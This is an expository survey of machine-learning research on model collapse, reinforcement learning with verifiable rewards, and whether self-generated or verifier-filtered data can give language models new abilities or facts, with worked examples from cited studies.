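A loop can lose variety even at temperature 1 with no truncation. Suppose a quantity follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance σ². Someone draws 10 samples, fits a new normal distribution to them, draws 10 samples from that, and continues. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance measures spread around the samples' own average, which always lies a little closer to them than the true average does. With 10 samples, the estimate is therefore 10% too low on average. After ten rounds, the expected variance is

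0.9¹⁰ × σ² ≈ 0.35σ²

A few runs that keep unusually high variance raise this average. In a typical run, measured by the geometric mean, only about 11% of the variance remains. The centre of the distribution also shifts randomly, and by the tenth round its position has a variance of 0.65σ². The loss of variance affects rare values most. At first, a value more than two standard deviations above the original mean turns up about once in 44 draws. If the variance fell to 0.35σ² and the centre stayed put, a value that high would turn up about once in 2,800. Larger samples greatly slow the loss. With 1,000 samples per round, ten rounds would remove only 1% of the variance.

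Researchers call the corresponding failure in AI "model collapse". *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) made it widely known. Each model in that study trained only on the previous model's output, and performance got worse from one generation to the next. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) explains that generated text seldom contains the rare material in the original data, so later models stop seeing it and forget it.

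Finite samples are only one source of the error that builds up over the rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two others. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution exactly, and training may not find the best network available. Both errors would remain even if every round used unlimited text.

### Keeping the original data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers keep the original data. The researchers trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new set of stories of the same size, which was used to train the next model from random weights. In one version of the experiment, the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other, the researchers added them to all the earlier stories.

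When newly generated stories replaced the previous training data each round, the loss on real stories kept rising, and by the eighth round a model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". When the generated stories were added to the existing data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. Models trained on an equally large set of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger dataset was not the main reason that adding stories worked better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the protection came from keeping data from a fixed outside source, whether or not a human wrote it.

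The Gaussian example shows why accumulation works. In round i, the 10 new samples make up only 1/i of the pool, so their random error shifts the pool's average by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much variance. The expected variance of the fitted distribution after n rounds is

σ² × (1 − 0.1/1²) × (1 − 0.1/2²) × … × (1 − 0.1/n²)

This comes to 85% of σ² after ten rounds and never falls below 84%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression. If fitting once adds an error E, replacing the data each round leads to an error of nE after n rounds, while accumulating it leads to an error of at most E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which stays below 1.65E.

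Generated data may not help a model even when the error is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes, citing work by Kazdan and colleagues, that a model trained on a large accumulation of synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own image models got slowly worse even with accumulation, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

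*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result, a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that error keeps growing from round to round, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that error stops shrinking as the dataset gets larger. Both results could hold, because a model's error could stay within limits and still stop shrinking.

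Developers train models differently from the setup in the classic collapse experiments. Vu and colleagues reviewed published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that developers reuse old datasets and add newer web text. They think the most realistic picture is that each new model trains on a sample from this growing pool, since computing power limits how much of it a developer can use. Evidence for the newest models is weaker, because most developers stopped describing their training data in detail after 2023. When developers fine-tune on a model's own text, they also start from pretrained weights and typically filter or check the text first.

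The generated text on the web also comes from many models. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI now writes up to 40% of the content on some popular sites, such as Quora. In their experiments, models trained on a mixture of real text and one another's output learned things from data that only another model had seen. They also became more alike on the tasks they shared.

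## Can outside checks take a model beyond its starting abilities?

A model that trains on its own unchecked text for many rounds tends to lose variety or break down. An outside check, such as a test suite or an answer key, provides a standard that doesn't change as the model does. It also adds information, though much less than the resulting gains might suggest.

### How much information a check adds

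If a check passes a share p of a model's answers, each verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. A rare pass carries a lot, but the many failures around it carry almost none.

| Pass rate | Information in a pass | Information in a failure | Average per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |
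| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.014 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 0.0014 bits | 0.011 bits |

At a pass rate of 1%, a thousand verdicts carry about 81 bits of information, or ten bytes. Choosing one of 1,024 samples, as in Branwen's example, adds at most 10 bits. It adds less if the choice is predictable or if many of the samples are alike, since choosing between two copies of the same answer adds no information.

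All these figures are upper limits, because a verdict adds Shannon information only to the extent that it doesn't follow from what the model already contains. Whether a program returns the right number follows from the task and the rules of the programming language, so a model that has learned both could in principle work out the verdict. Running the program mainly replaces a long computation that the model would probably get wrong.

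Filtering also selects only from answers the model wrote. If a fraction p of the samples pass, filtering makes passing answers 1/p times as common in the training text, or 100 times as common at a pass rate of 1%. If no samples pass, there is nothing to train on.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran into this last problem in *STaR*, where they used an answer key to teach a model to reason. They showed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, ten questions with worked reasoning, then had it write reasoning and an answer for each question in a large training set. They fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the reasoning that ended in the right answer and used the new model to write the reasoning for the next round. The loop stalled once the model solved no new training questions.

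To fix this, they took each question the model had got wrong, put the right answer in the prompt, and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on this reasoning as if the model had produced it without seeing the answer.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, the final model scored 72.5%. GPT-J scored 60.0% after training to give the answers directly, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. The answers to all 9,741 training questions contain at most 22,600 bits, or less than 3 kilobytes. Direct training used the same answers, so the extra 12.5 points must have come from the reasoning the model wrote. Some of that reasoning was probably bad, because a random guess among five options passes the check 20% of the time.

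The results in arithmetic look more like a new ability. With examples in its prompt, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right and almost none of the longer ones. After 16 rounds of training, the model scored 89.5% on sums of numbers with up to five digits. But the original model's near-zero scores come from single attempts, so we can't infer from them how often it would have succeeded in several hundred attempts.

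### Llama 3 and execution feedback

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models got significantly better at writing code when they trained on code written by a larger model. The 405-billion-parameter model did not improve when it trained on its own unchecked code, and could get worse.

Meta's researchers therefore added execution feedback. The model wrote programming problems inspired by snippets of existing code, solved them, and wrote tests for its solutions. Software checked the syntax and ran the tests, and the model revised whatever failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Only the dialogues that passed every check, about a million, went into the training data.

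Meta's paper does not establish that a model's own outputs help only with execution feedback, though it is sometimes read that way. It describes the early experiments in one sentence, without scores. Meta also trained on about 1.2 million dialogues in which the model explained, documented or debugged code and judged the quality itself, using the original code as a reference. Apple later achieved gains by training on unchecked programs, so the early failure does not extend to every model and sampling method.

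The outside check in Meta's loop was also fairly weak. The model wrote the tests and could change a test when a solution failed it. The syntax checker and interpreter could show that the code ran and passed the tests, but not that the code or the tests matched the problem.

### A strict check and a lenient one

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed only the check to isolate its effect. The task was to write a complete video game for Godot, a free game engine, from a one-paragraph description. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 finished games. In each later round, the current model wrote eight games for every training description, and a program tried to launch them. The researchers added the games that launched without errors to the original 111 and trained Qwen3-14B afresh on the enlarged set.

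They tested the models on 25 descriptions from four kinds of game that were not in the training data.

| | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that launch without errors | 8.8% | 13.6% | 30.9% | 42.2% |
| Games that launch and fit the description | 5.0% | 7.4% | 12.4% | 14.4% |
| Descriptions with at least one clean launch in 32 tries | 84% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

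In the first round, 73 of 888 games passed, so the verdicts carried at most about 364 bits (46 bytes) of information. A more lenient check, which ignored most errors, passed 887 of the same games, so its verdicts carried only about 11 bits. When the researchers trained on an equal number of games that had passed the lenient check, the launch rate was 8.6%, no better than before.

The model improved most at what the check measured. Before the loop, about 57% of the games that launched also matched their description, according to a judge not used in training. After three rounds, only 34% did. The number of good games still nearly tripled, but the launch rate overstates the improvement.

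In a second experiment, the team used programming problems with hidden tests and varied how much of the training data was correct. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points when it trained only on correct programs, by 3.6 points when half were correct, and by 1.9 points when a quarter were correct. Mistakenly rejecting three quarters of the correct programs did no measurable harm, as long as the number of training examples stayed the same. Such mistakes are more serious in reinforcement learning, because the update makes a wrongly rejected answer less likely.

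### When the base model overtakes the trained one

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the outside check is a program that marks each attempt right or wrong throughout training. This method produced much of the progress in AI reasoning, and many researchers assumed it taught models new ways to solve problems, as self-play had done for AlphaZero.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which tested Qwen and Llama models on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained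 version when both had 128 attempts.

The pass@k curves of the base and trained models can cross. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems 2% of the time, and training might raise that rate to 90% on 60 of them but lower it to zero on the other 40. Pass@1 would then rise from 2% to 54%, while pass@256 would fall from 99% to 60%.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and had given at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck.

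The paper also argues that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning, because the base model gave that reasoning a low perplexity. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability per token, so a few unlikely steps hardly affect it over a long solution. A low value shows that the text was typical of the base model, but not how often the base model would have reached the right answer. This analysis also covered only two problems. The pass@k results are better evidence because they count actual successes.

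By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. We would expect this if DeepSeek-R1's solutions contained methods that the Qwen model rarely or never produced on its own.

### Does the crossing rule out new abilities?

The best-known counterexample is ProRL, a 2025 experiment in which Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small reasoning model with reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual. They used a mix of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and periodically reset the reference model, which limits how far the trained model can move from it. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt they sampled.

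A run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all of 256 attempts 77% of the time. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) found that apparent success rates of zero were due to too few samples in an experiment with short text-editing programs. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on programs it had written and an exact checker had confirmed. In all four training runs, the trained model solved more tasks than the base model with 8 attempts, but fewer with 64. Strozzi used supervised fine-tuning for only a few rounds, so the result does not refute ProRL.

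A falling pass@256 doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new, either. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model typically makes only eight attempts at each problem during training. One success in eight suggests a success rate of about 12.5%, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can keep narrowing the model's range of solutions. In the paper's run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

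Early in that run, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Sampling luck could account for some of these changes. In a second, more convincing test, the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

That result is surprising because problems without a correct attempt seem to offer nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard training tends to stay within the base model's limits. But when every attempt is wrong, training can still make those wrong answers less probable, which leaves more probability for all other answers. The verdicts reveal very little about the right answer, so the gain probably comes from the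 model trying a wider range of solutions.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that short training runs mostly elicit abilities the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts, but they were not very hard for it, since it solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt. The study also found that much of the gain from short training came from the format of the answers, and that longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

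Studies of models' internal activity disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs the model favours without changing how it represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 patterns of activity linked to reasoning that were negligible early in training but clear by the end, and many existing patterns that grew stronger. A new internal pattern doesn't necessarily let a model solve new problems, so neither finding can replace counting the problems it solves.

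### Combining known skills

Training on checked solutions to easy problems can enable a model to solve much harder ones if it improves a skill that the harder problems use many times. Suppose a model gets each step of a solution right 10% of the time. It solves two-step problems 1% of the time, which is often enough for a checker to find correct solutions, but it solves ten-step problems only once in ten billion attempts. If training on two-step problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve about 60% of ten-step problems. The training data included no ten-step solutions, and no realistic amount of sampling from the starting model would have produced one.

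Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found this kind of growth in an artificial task. They taught a model a set of functions that change strings of letters, then trained it by reinforcement learning to apply one function to the result of another. For example, if f reverses a word and g doubles its first letter, then g(f("cat")) is "ttac". The model learned to handle combinations it had not seen, including some with more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task once the model knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results.

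The model learned to combine functions only when the training problems required it. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model good at those functions but not at combining them. They also argue that Yue and colleagues' finding holds only for tasks on which the base model already does well given many attempts.

*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar limit in mathematics. After training on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill but rarely solved problems that required two of them together. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, although training on the combined tasks also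 improves the separate skills.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied what models learn to combine using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Training helped models solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and with trees of unfamiliar shapes. The models learned balanced trees first, and continued to struggle with some shapes in which most of the calculations are on one side.

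*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tested whether the starting model could have found the combinations with more samples, using a network whose entire pretraining data the researchers had designed. The network first learned simple rules for rewriting symbols, then trained with only a right-or-wrong reward for its final answer. After this training, it solved new problems that the pretrained network rarely solved even with many more samples. Fine-tuning on correct samples alone, as in STaR, helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

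*Select and Improve* (2026) gives less reason to expect new strategies. The researchers taught networks to solve arithmetic problems by reasoning forward, backward, or either way at random. Reinforcement learning then extended each method to longer problems. Networks that knew only one method improved on the type of problem that suited it, but they made essentially no progress on the other type and did not invent the other method. The network that knew both methods learned to choose between them.

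Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine steps it already knows into longer solutions that it would almost never have produced before. There is much less evidence that it can teach a kind of step the model lacks. The clearest cases come from small artificial tasks, where researchers control what the model knows beforehand. With a commercial model, no one can be sure that the combination wasn't already in the pretraining data.

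### Does accessible support depend on the budget?

Li and Liu, who separate elicitation from capability creation by what a model can practically produce within a budget, call that set of behaviours its accessible support. They distinguish four situations:

- The model already produces the behaviour regularly, and training makes it more dependable.
- The behaviour is rare but turns up in a large sample, and a reward can make it common.
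- The behaviour lies behind a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes. Search, rewards for partial progress or the use of tools may get the model through.
- The model gives the behaviour no probability at all, so training needs new information or a different process.

Li and Liu treat the last case as a limit, since language models give some probability to nearly every string.

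Their mathematics shows why elicitation can look like creation. As in the theory of sharpening, reinforcement learning with a reward R and a divergence penalty of strength β ideally produces a tilted version q of the base model p₀. Any two answers a and b then satisfy

log( q(a) / q(b) ) = log( p₀(a) / p₀(b) ) + ( R(a) − R(b) ) / β

Suppose a right answer has reward 1, and a wrong one has reward 0 but starts out 1,000 times more probable. At β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by e⁵, or about 148, which leaves the wrong answer almost seven times more probable. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the right answer becomes 22 times more probable than the wrong one. A modest change in β can therefore make an answer look new, even though the formula only reweights what the base model could already write.

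Whether training elicits an ability or creates one depends on how many attempts the starting model gets, as the video-game experiment shows. The model from before the loop produced no working game for four of the 25 test descriptions in 32 attempts each, while the final model produced some for all four. Judged by 32 attempts per description, the loop had created an ability. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues then drew 512 new samples per description from the earlier model.

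| Description | Earlier model, successes in 512 | Its chance of at least one success in 32 | Final model, successes in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 61% | 17 |
| B | 23 | 77% | 25 |
| C | 3 | 17% | 6 |
| D | 5 | 27% | 8 |

With 512 attempts, the model could already succeed at all four games before training, so the researchers themselves conclude that the same training counts as elicitation by that standard. One attempt by the final model was as effective as 25 to 35 attempts by the earlier one. This ratio is more informative than either label because it doesn't depend on how many attempts are allowed.

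The search procedure matters as well as the number of attempts. In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 197 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed 64 times each, even after reinforcement learning had stopped improving it. Without changing its weights, they had the model compare a failed attempt with a reference solution and write a hint that did not reveal the answer. The model then continued from a point partway through the attempt, using the hint to choose among tokens that had a probability above 2% without the hint. It solved 147 of the 197 problems within four rounds.

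Every token in these solutions was plausible for the unaided model, but that doesn't mean the model could have found a whole solution on its own. Up to 49 tokens can each have a probability above 2%, so the hint can contribute up to 5.6 bits of information at every step. Over a hundred tokens, it could contribute far more than a pass-or-fail verdict does. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on its guided solutions and resumed reinforcement learning, its average score on three mathematics competitions peaked at 66.8%, compared with 61.9% for reinforcement learning alone.

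Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the model, the sampling method, the check and the computing budget. Two researchers can therefore classify the same training run differently without disagreeing about any fact. The choice of budget matters most when training makes a model tens of times more efficient, as it did with the games, and hardly matters when the starting model would need billions of attempts, as in the ten-step example.

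*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that gains and losses can cancel out in an overall score. It recommends reporting which problems the base model could solve but the trained model could not.

### The proofs of 2026

In 2026, language models solved mathematical problems that had been open for years. Proof-checking programs confirmed many of the solutions step by step.

Language models have solved open problems, and they could not have copied those solutions from their pretraining text, so they can reach conclusions that nobody had written down. These conclusions are new in the same sense as AlphaZero's chess. Its play followed from the rules of the game, and a theorem follows from axioms the models had already learned. A proof checker is also well suited to training as an outside check, because it can confirm a proof without an answer key.

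Pretraining, reinforcement learning with checked answers, and long searches at the time of use could all have helped the models find these proofs, but nobody can tell from the proofs alone how much each contributed. A developer could find out more by having its base model attempt the same problems a very large number of times and counting how many of its proofs pass the checker.

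## Can self-generated text teach a model new facts?

A model can learn a new fact from its own text only if the fact follows from information already in its weights, as a theorem it reaches by reasoning might, or if a document or other outside source supplied the fact while the model was writing.

### Facts the model has but cannot state

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) attribute such failures to word order in the training text, because a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A.

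"The Reversal Curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*, with 30 wordings of each. Half of the tested facts always appeared with the name first, and the other half with the description first. For the description-first facts, the largest model answered 96.7% of new prompts correctly in the trained order and 0.1% in the reverse order. For the name-first facts, it answered 50% and 0% correctly. When a prompt gave the description from a name-first fact, the right name was no more probable than a random one, so drawing more samples would only have produced more guesses.

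Yet models can easily reverse a fact that is in their prompt. A model training only on its own outputs can therefore write down what it knows about Daphne Barrington, read that sentence, write the reversed version and train on it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, got a similar benefit without any reasoning by the model by training on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions, although the backward copies contained no new facts.

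Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had Llama-2-7B work out consequences more generally. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Their method has four steps:

1. Seeds. The model writes some factual claims, or the researchers supply them.
2. Expansion. For each seed, the model writes statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it.
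3. Consistency. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. A program then finds the most probable set of verdicts, on the condition that if a seed is true, its implications are true and its contradictions false.
4. Training. The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements that came out as true.

Suppose the seed is "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the model gives it a 0.6 probability of being true. It gives 0.2 to the implication "Australia's parliament meets in Sydney" and 0.9 to the contradiction "Canberra is the capital of Australia". If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, which gives a combined probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the most probable combination is a false implication and a true contradiction, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The program therefore rejects the seed, even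 though the model rated it more likely true than false.

Akyürek and colleagues also prove that a simplified version, without the consistency step, improves the answer to a question if the seeds are right with probability at least p* and reading a right seed makes the model, on average, at least 1/p* times as likely to answer correctly. For example, suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and 80% of its seeds are right. If a right seed raises that 40% to 55%, at least 0.8 × 0.55 = 44% of the model's training answers will be right, even if every wrong seed leads to a wrong answer. The method cannot help with a noun's gender if no related fact makes the right answer more likely.

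Training a model on claims it had written raised its accuracy on a true-or-false test from 71.7% to 83.5%. Deduction may explain only a small part of this gain, because training on the seeds alone reached 80.0%, and results varied by several points between runs. Some of the gain could also come from practice at judging whether claims are true. The model became more consistent as well. After training, it called two opposite claims both true in 19.2% of cases, down from 34.4%.

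The reversal test gives clearer evidence of deduction. The researchers supplied facts in one order, the model wrote implications of them, and the test questions reversed the order. On facts about celebrities' parents, the model answered 2.2% of the reversed questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% after deductive closure training. The gains were much smaller on two sets of facts about people and their descriptions, where accuracy rose from 3.7% to 10.7% and from 3.0% to 15.7%. A prompt that asked for reversals would probably have worked better, but the researchers wanted to test a general one.

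Other consequences depend on combining a new fact with old ones. When a country gets a new prime minister, the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse changes too. When researchers supplied ten such new facts, ordinary fine-tuning let the model answer 0.7% of the questions that depended on them. When the model first recalled related facts from its own background knowledge and then reasoned out implications in writing, it answered 41.7%. With 1,000 new facts, the best version of this method answered only 15.4%.

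### Facts from a document

Training a model directly on a document often teaches it little. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, trained Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. The model answered 39.5% of four-option questions about these texts correctly before training, and fewer afterwards. Language models seem to need hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, and a small collection may state each fact only once.

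The researchers' method, EntiGraph, produces that variety:

1. A language model reads a document and lists the people, places and ideas in it.
2. For each pair and for triplets of these, it reads the document again and writes about how they are related.
3. The researchers continue pretraining another model on all of this text.

EntiGraph used GPT-4 to expand the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, and training on the expanded text raised Llama's accuracy to 56.2%. This was not self-training, because GPT-4 wrote the text. But GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents, so its prior knowledge can't explain the whole result.

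Yang, Band and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why rewriting helps. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model that trains on the document may learn both connections but not the one between A and C. EntiGraph writes that connection down. Suppose a document mentions a large number of things, each with an average of λ links to others, placed at random. As EntiGraph writes more text, the share of all pairs that it connects approaches

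(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

For λ = 3, ρ is about 0.06 and the limit is 88%, though with 1,000 things the document would state only 0.3% of these connections. For λ = 1.5, the limit is 34%. The method can only add connections that a chain of links in the document supports, however much text it produces, so the researchers describe it as rearranging knowledge, not creating it. Like the chess programs' training, it makes existing information easier for a limited learner to use.

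Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rephrase the same articles and books hundreds of times, then trained it on its own versions instead of a stronger teacher's. Its accuracy rose by 16.6 points, almost exactly as much as with GPT-4's text, although the two experiments started from different versions of Llama. Rephrasing with a 70-billion-parameter model added only another 1.2 points. The rephrasing model's knowledge evidently mattered much less than the documents.

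The usual alternative to training is retrieval, in which a program searches the documents for relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from each approach.

| Documents and writer | Training on the originals | Training on rewritten text | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and books, rewritten by GPT-4 | Negative | +16.7 | +20.9 |
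| Articles and books, rewritten by the model itself | At most +3.5 | +16.6 | – |
| Anatomy textbook, rewritten by the model itself | At most +1.5 | At most +3.0 | +12.6 |

GPT-4's rewriting recovered 80% of the benefit of retrieval for the articles and books, but the model's own rewriting recovered less than a quarter for anatomy. Kotha and colleagues suggest that the questions explain the difference. People wrote the questions about the articles to test what was in them, while the anatomy questions probably did not come from the textbook. Rewriting can also help when combined with retrieval, since Llama scored 62.6% with both and 60.4% with retrieval alone. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the 80% figure but treats learning without an outside teacher as a separate question.

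### Learning to write better notes

Rephrasing follows a fixed prompt, but a model can also learn which kinds of notes are most useful to train on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a system that does this. Qwen2.5-7B reads a short passage and lists its implications, and the researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on the passage and the list. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

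To improve the notes, the researchers had the model write five lists for each of 50 passages, then trained a separate copy of the model on each list and tested it. They trained the model to write lists like the one that had led to the best answers for each passage, and repeated the process with another 50 passages. The table shows accuracy on 974 questions about 200 new passages.

| Training text | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
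|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and notes from SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL leads GPT-4.1 by only about seven questions on single passages, but by more with all 200 passages. The questions and answers that guided its training were an outside signal, but they were about other passages. Choosing one of five lists for each of 100 passages supplies at most 100 × log₂ 5 ≈ 232 bits, or 29 bytes. That selection taught the model how to write notes, while the facts came from the new passages.

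When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell.

### Moving answers into the weights

Self-distillation is another way to store outside information. As in context distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher sees the extra material. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, studied which of the two should write the training text.

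When the teacher writes the training text, the student trains on text it would not have produced. The student can write the text instead, but its answers may soon become vague. The teacher's predictions for how to continue a vague answer differ little from the student's, which leaves little to correct. On questions about a cyclone, the average divergence between teacher and student fell from between 1.5 and 2.0 near the start of the student's answers to about 0.5 by the 75th token.

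Talaei and colleagues therefore let both write:

1. At each position, the student and teacher each calculate probabilities for the next token, given the same answer so far.
2. If the two sets of probabilities differ by more than a chosen threshold, the program samples the token from the teacher. Otherwise it samples from the student.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at every position, whichever of them supplied the token.

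In one example, the answer begins "Marketing team is". The student would continue with a generic description, but the teacher takes over and starts to write about who leads the team.

The researchers tested the method on a memo about a fictional company, a Wikipedia article about a cyclone that struck after the model's training data ended, and a set of chemistry questions. On all three, the method came within 1.4 points of the accuracy achieved by training on student-written text, and it used 38% to 69% fewer training tokens. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the cyclone questions was below 20% before training, and even training on text written only by the teacher raised it to 78%.

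In a separate chemistry experiment, the new method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 34.2% to 73.5%. The model's average score on six general tests fell by 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 points when the student wrote all the training text and about 6.6 when the teacher did.

The teacher did not see the memo or the article. Its extra material was each training question with the correct answer, so the facts came from the answers. The researchers used 1,129 training questions about the single cyclone article, and many of the 100 test questions probably asked about facts those answers had already covered.

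Talaei and colleagues also compared their method with a form of retrieval. Qwen3-4B scored 66.3% on chemistry after training, while the original model scored 65.9% with four similar solved questions in its prompt. The retrieved material was solved questions, not source documents, and chemistry questions test reasoning as well as facts, so this result doesn't conflict with the evidence that looking things up recovers more.

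### Facts found nowhere in the loop

Suppose a model has never seen certain French nouns, and nothing it knows, including their endings, gives a clue to their gender. If 60% of these nouns are masculine, the model does best by guessing masculine every time, which will be right 60% of the time. Training on its own majority answers could make it completely confident, but would not raise its accuracy above 60%.

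Training on facts a model doesn't know can also damage what it does know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which facts PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, already knew. They used ten different prompts to collect 170 answers to each question, and classed a fact as unknown if no answer was right. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions with correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts.

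The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could have answered before. The researchers summarized the relation as

test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points.

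When every training fact was unknown to the model, accuracy was 37.5% if training stopped early and 25.8% after long training. On the test questions the model had known best, the longer training lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 55.8%. Learning one set of unknown facts also did almost nothing to help the model answer questions about others. In these comparisons, it never answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

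Training on facts the model sometimes got right produced the highest accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% from training on facts it always got right. Here fine-tuning made the model better at using what it already knew, as the elicitation account predicts.

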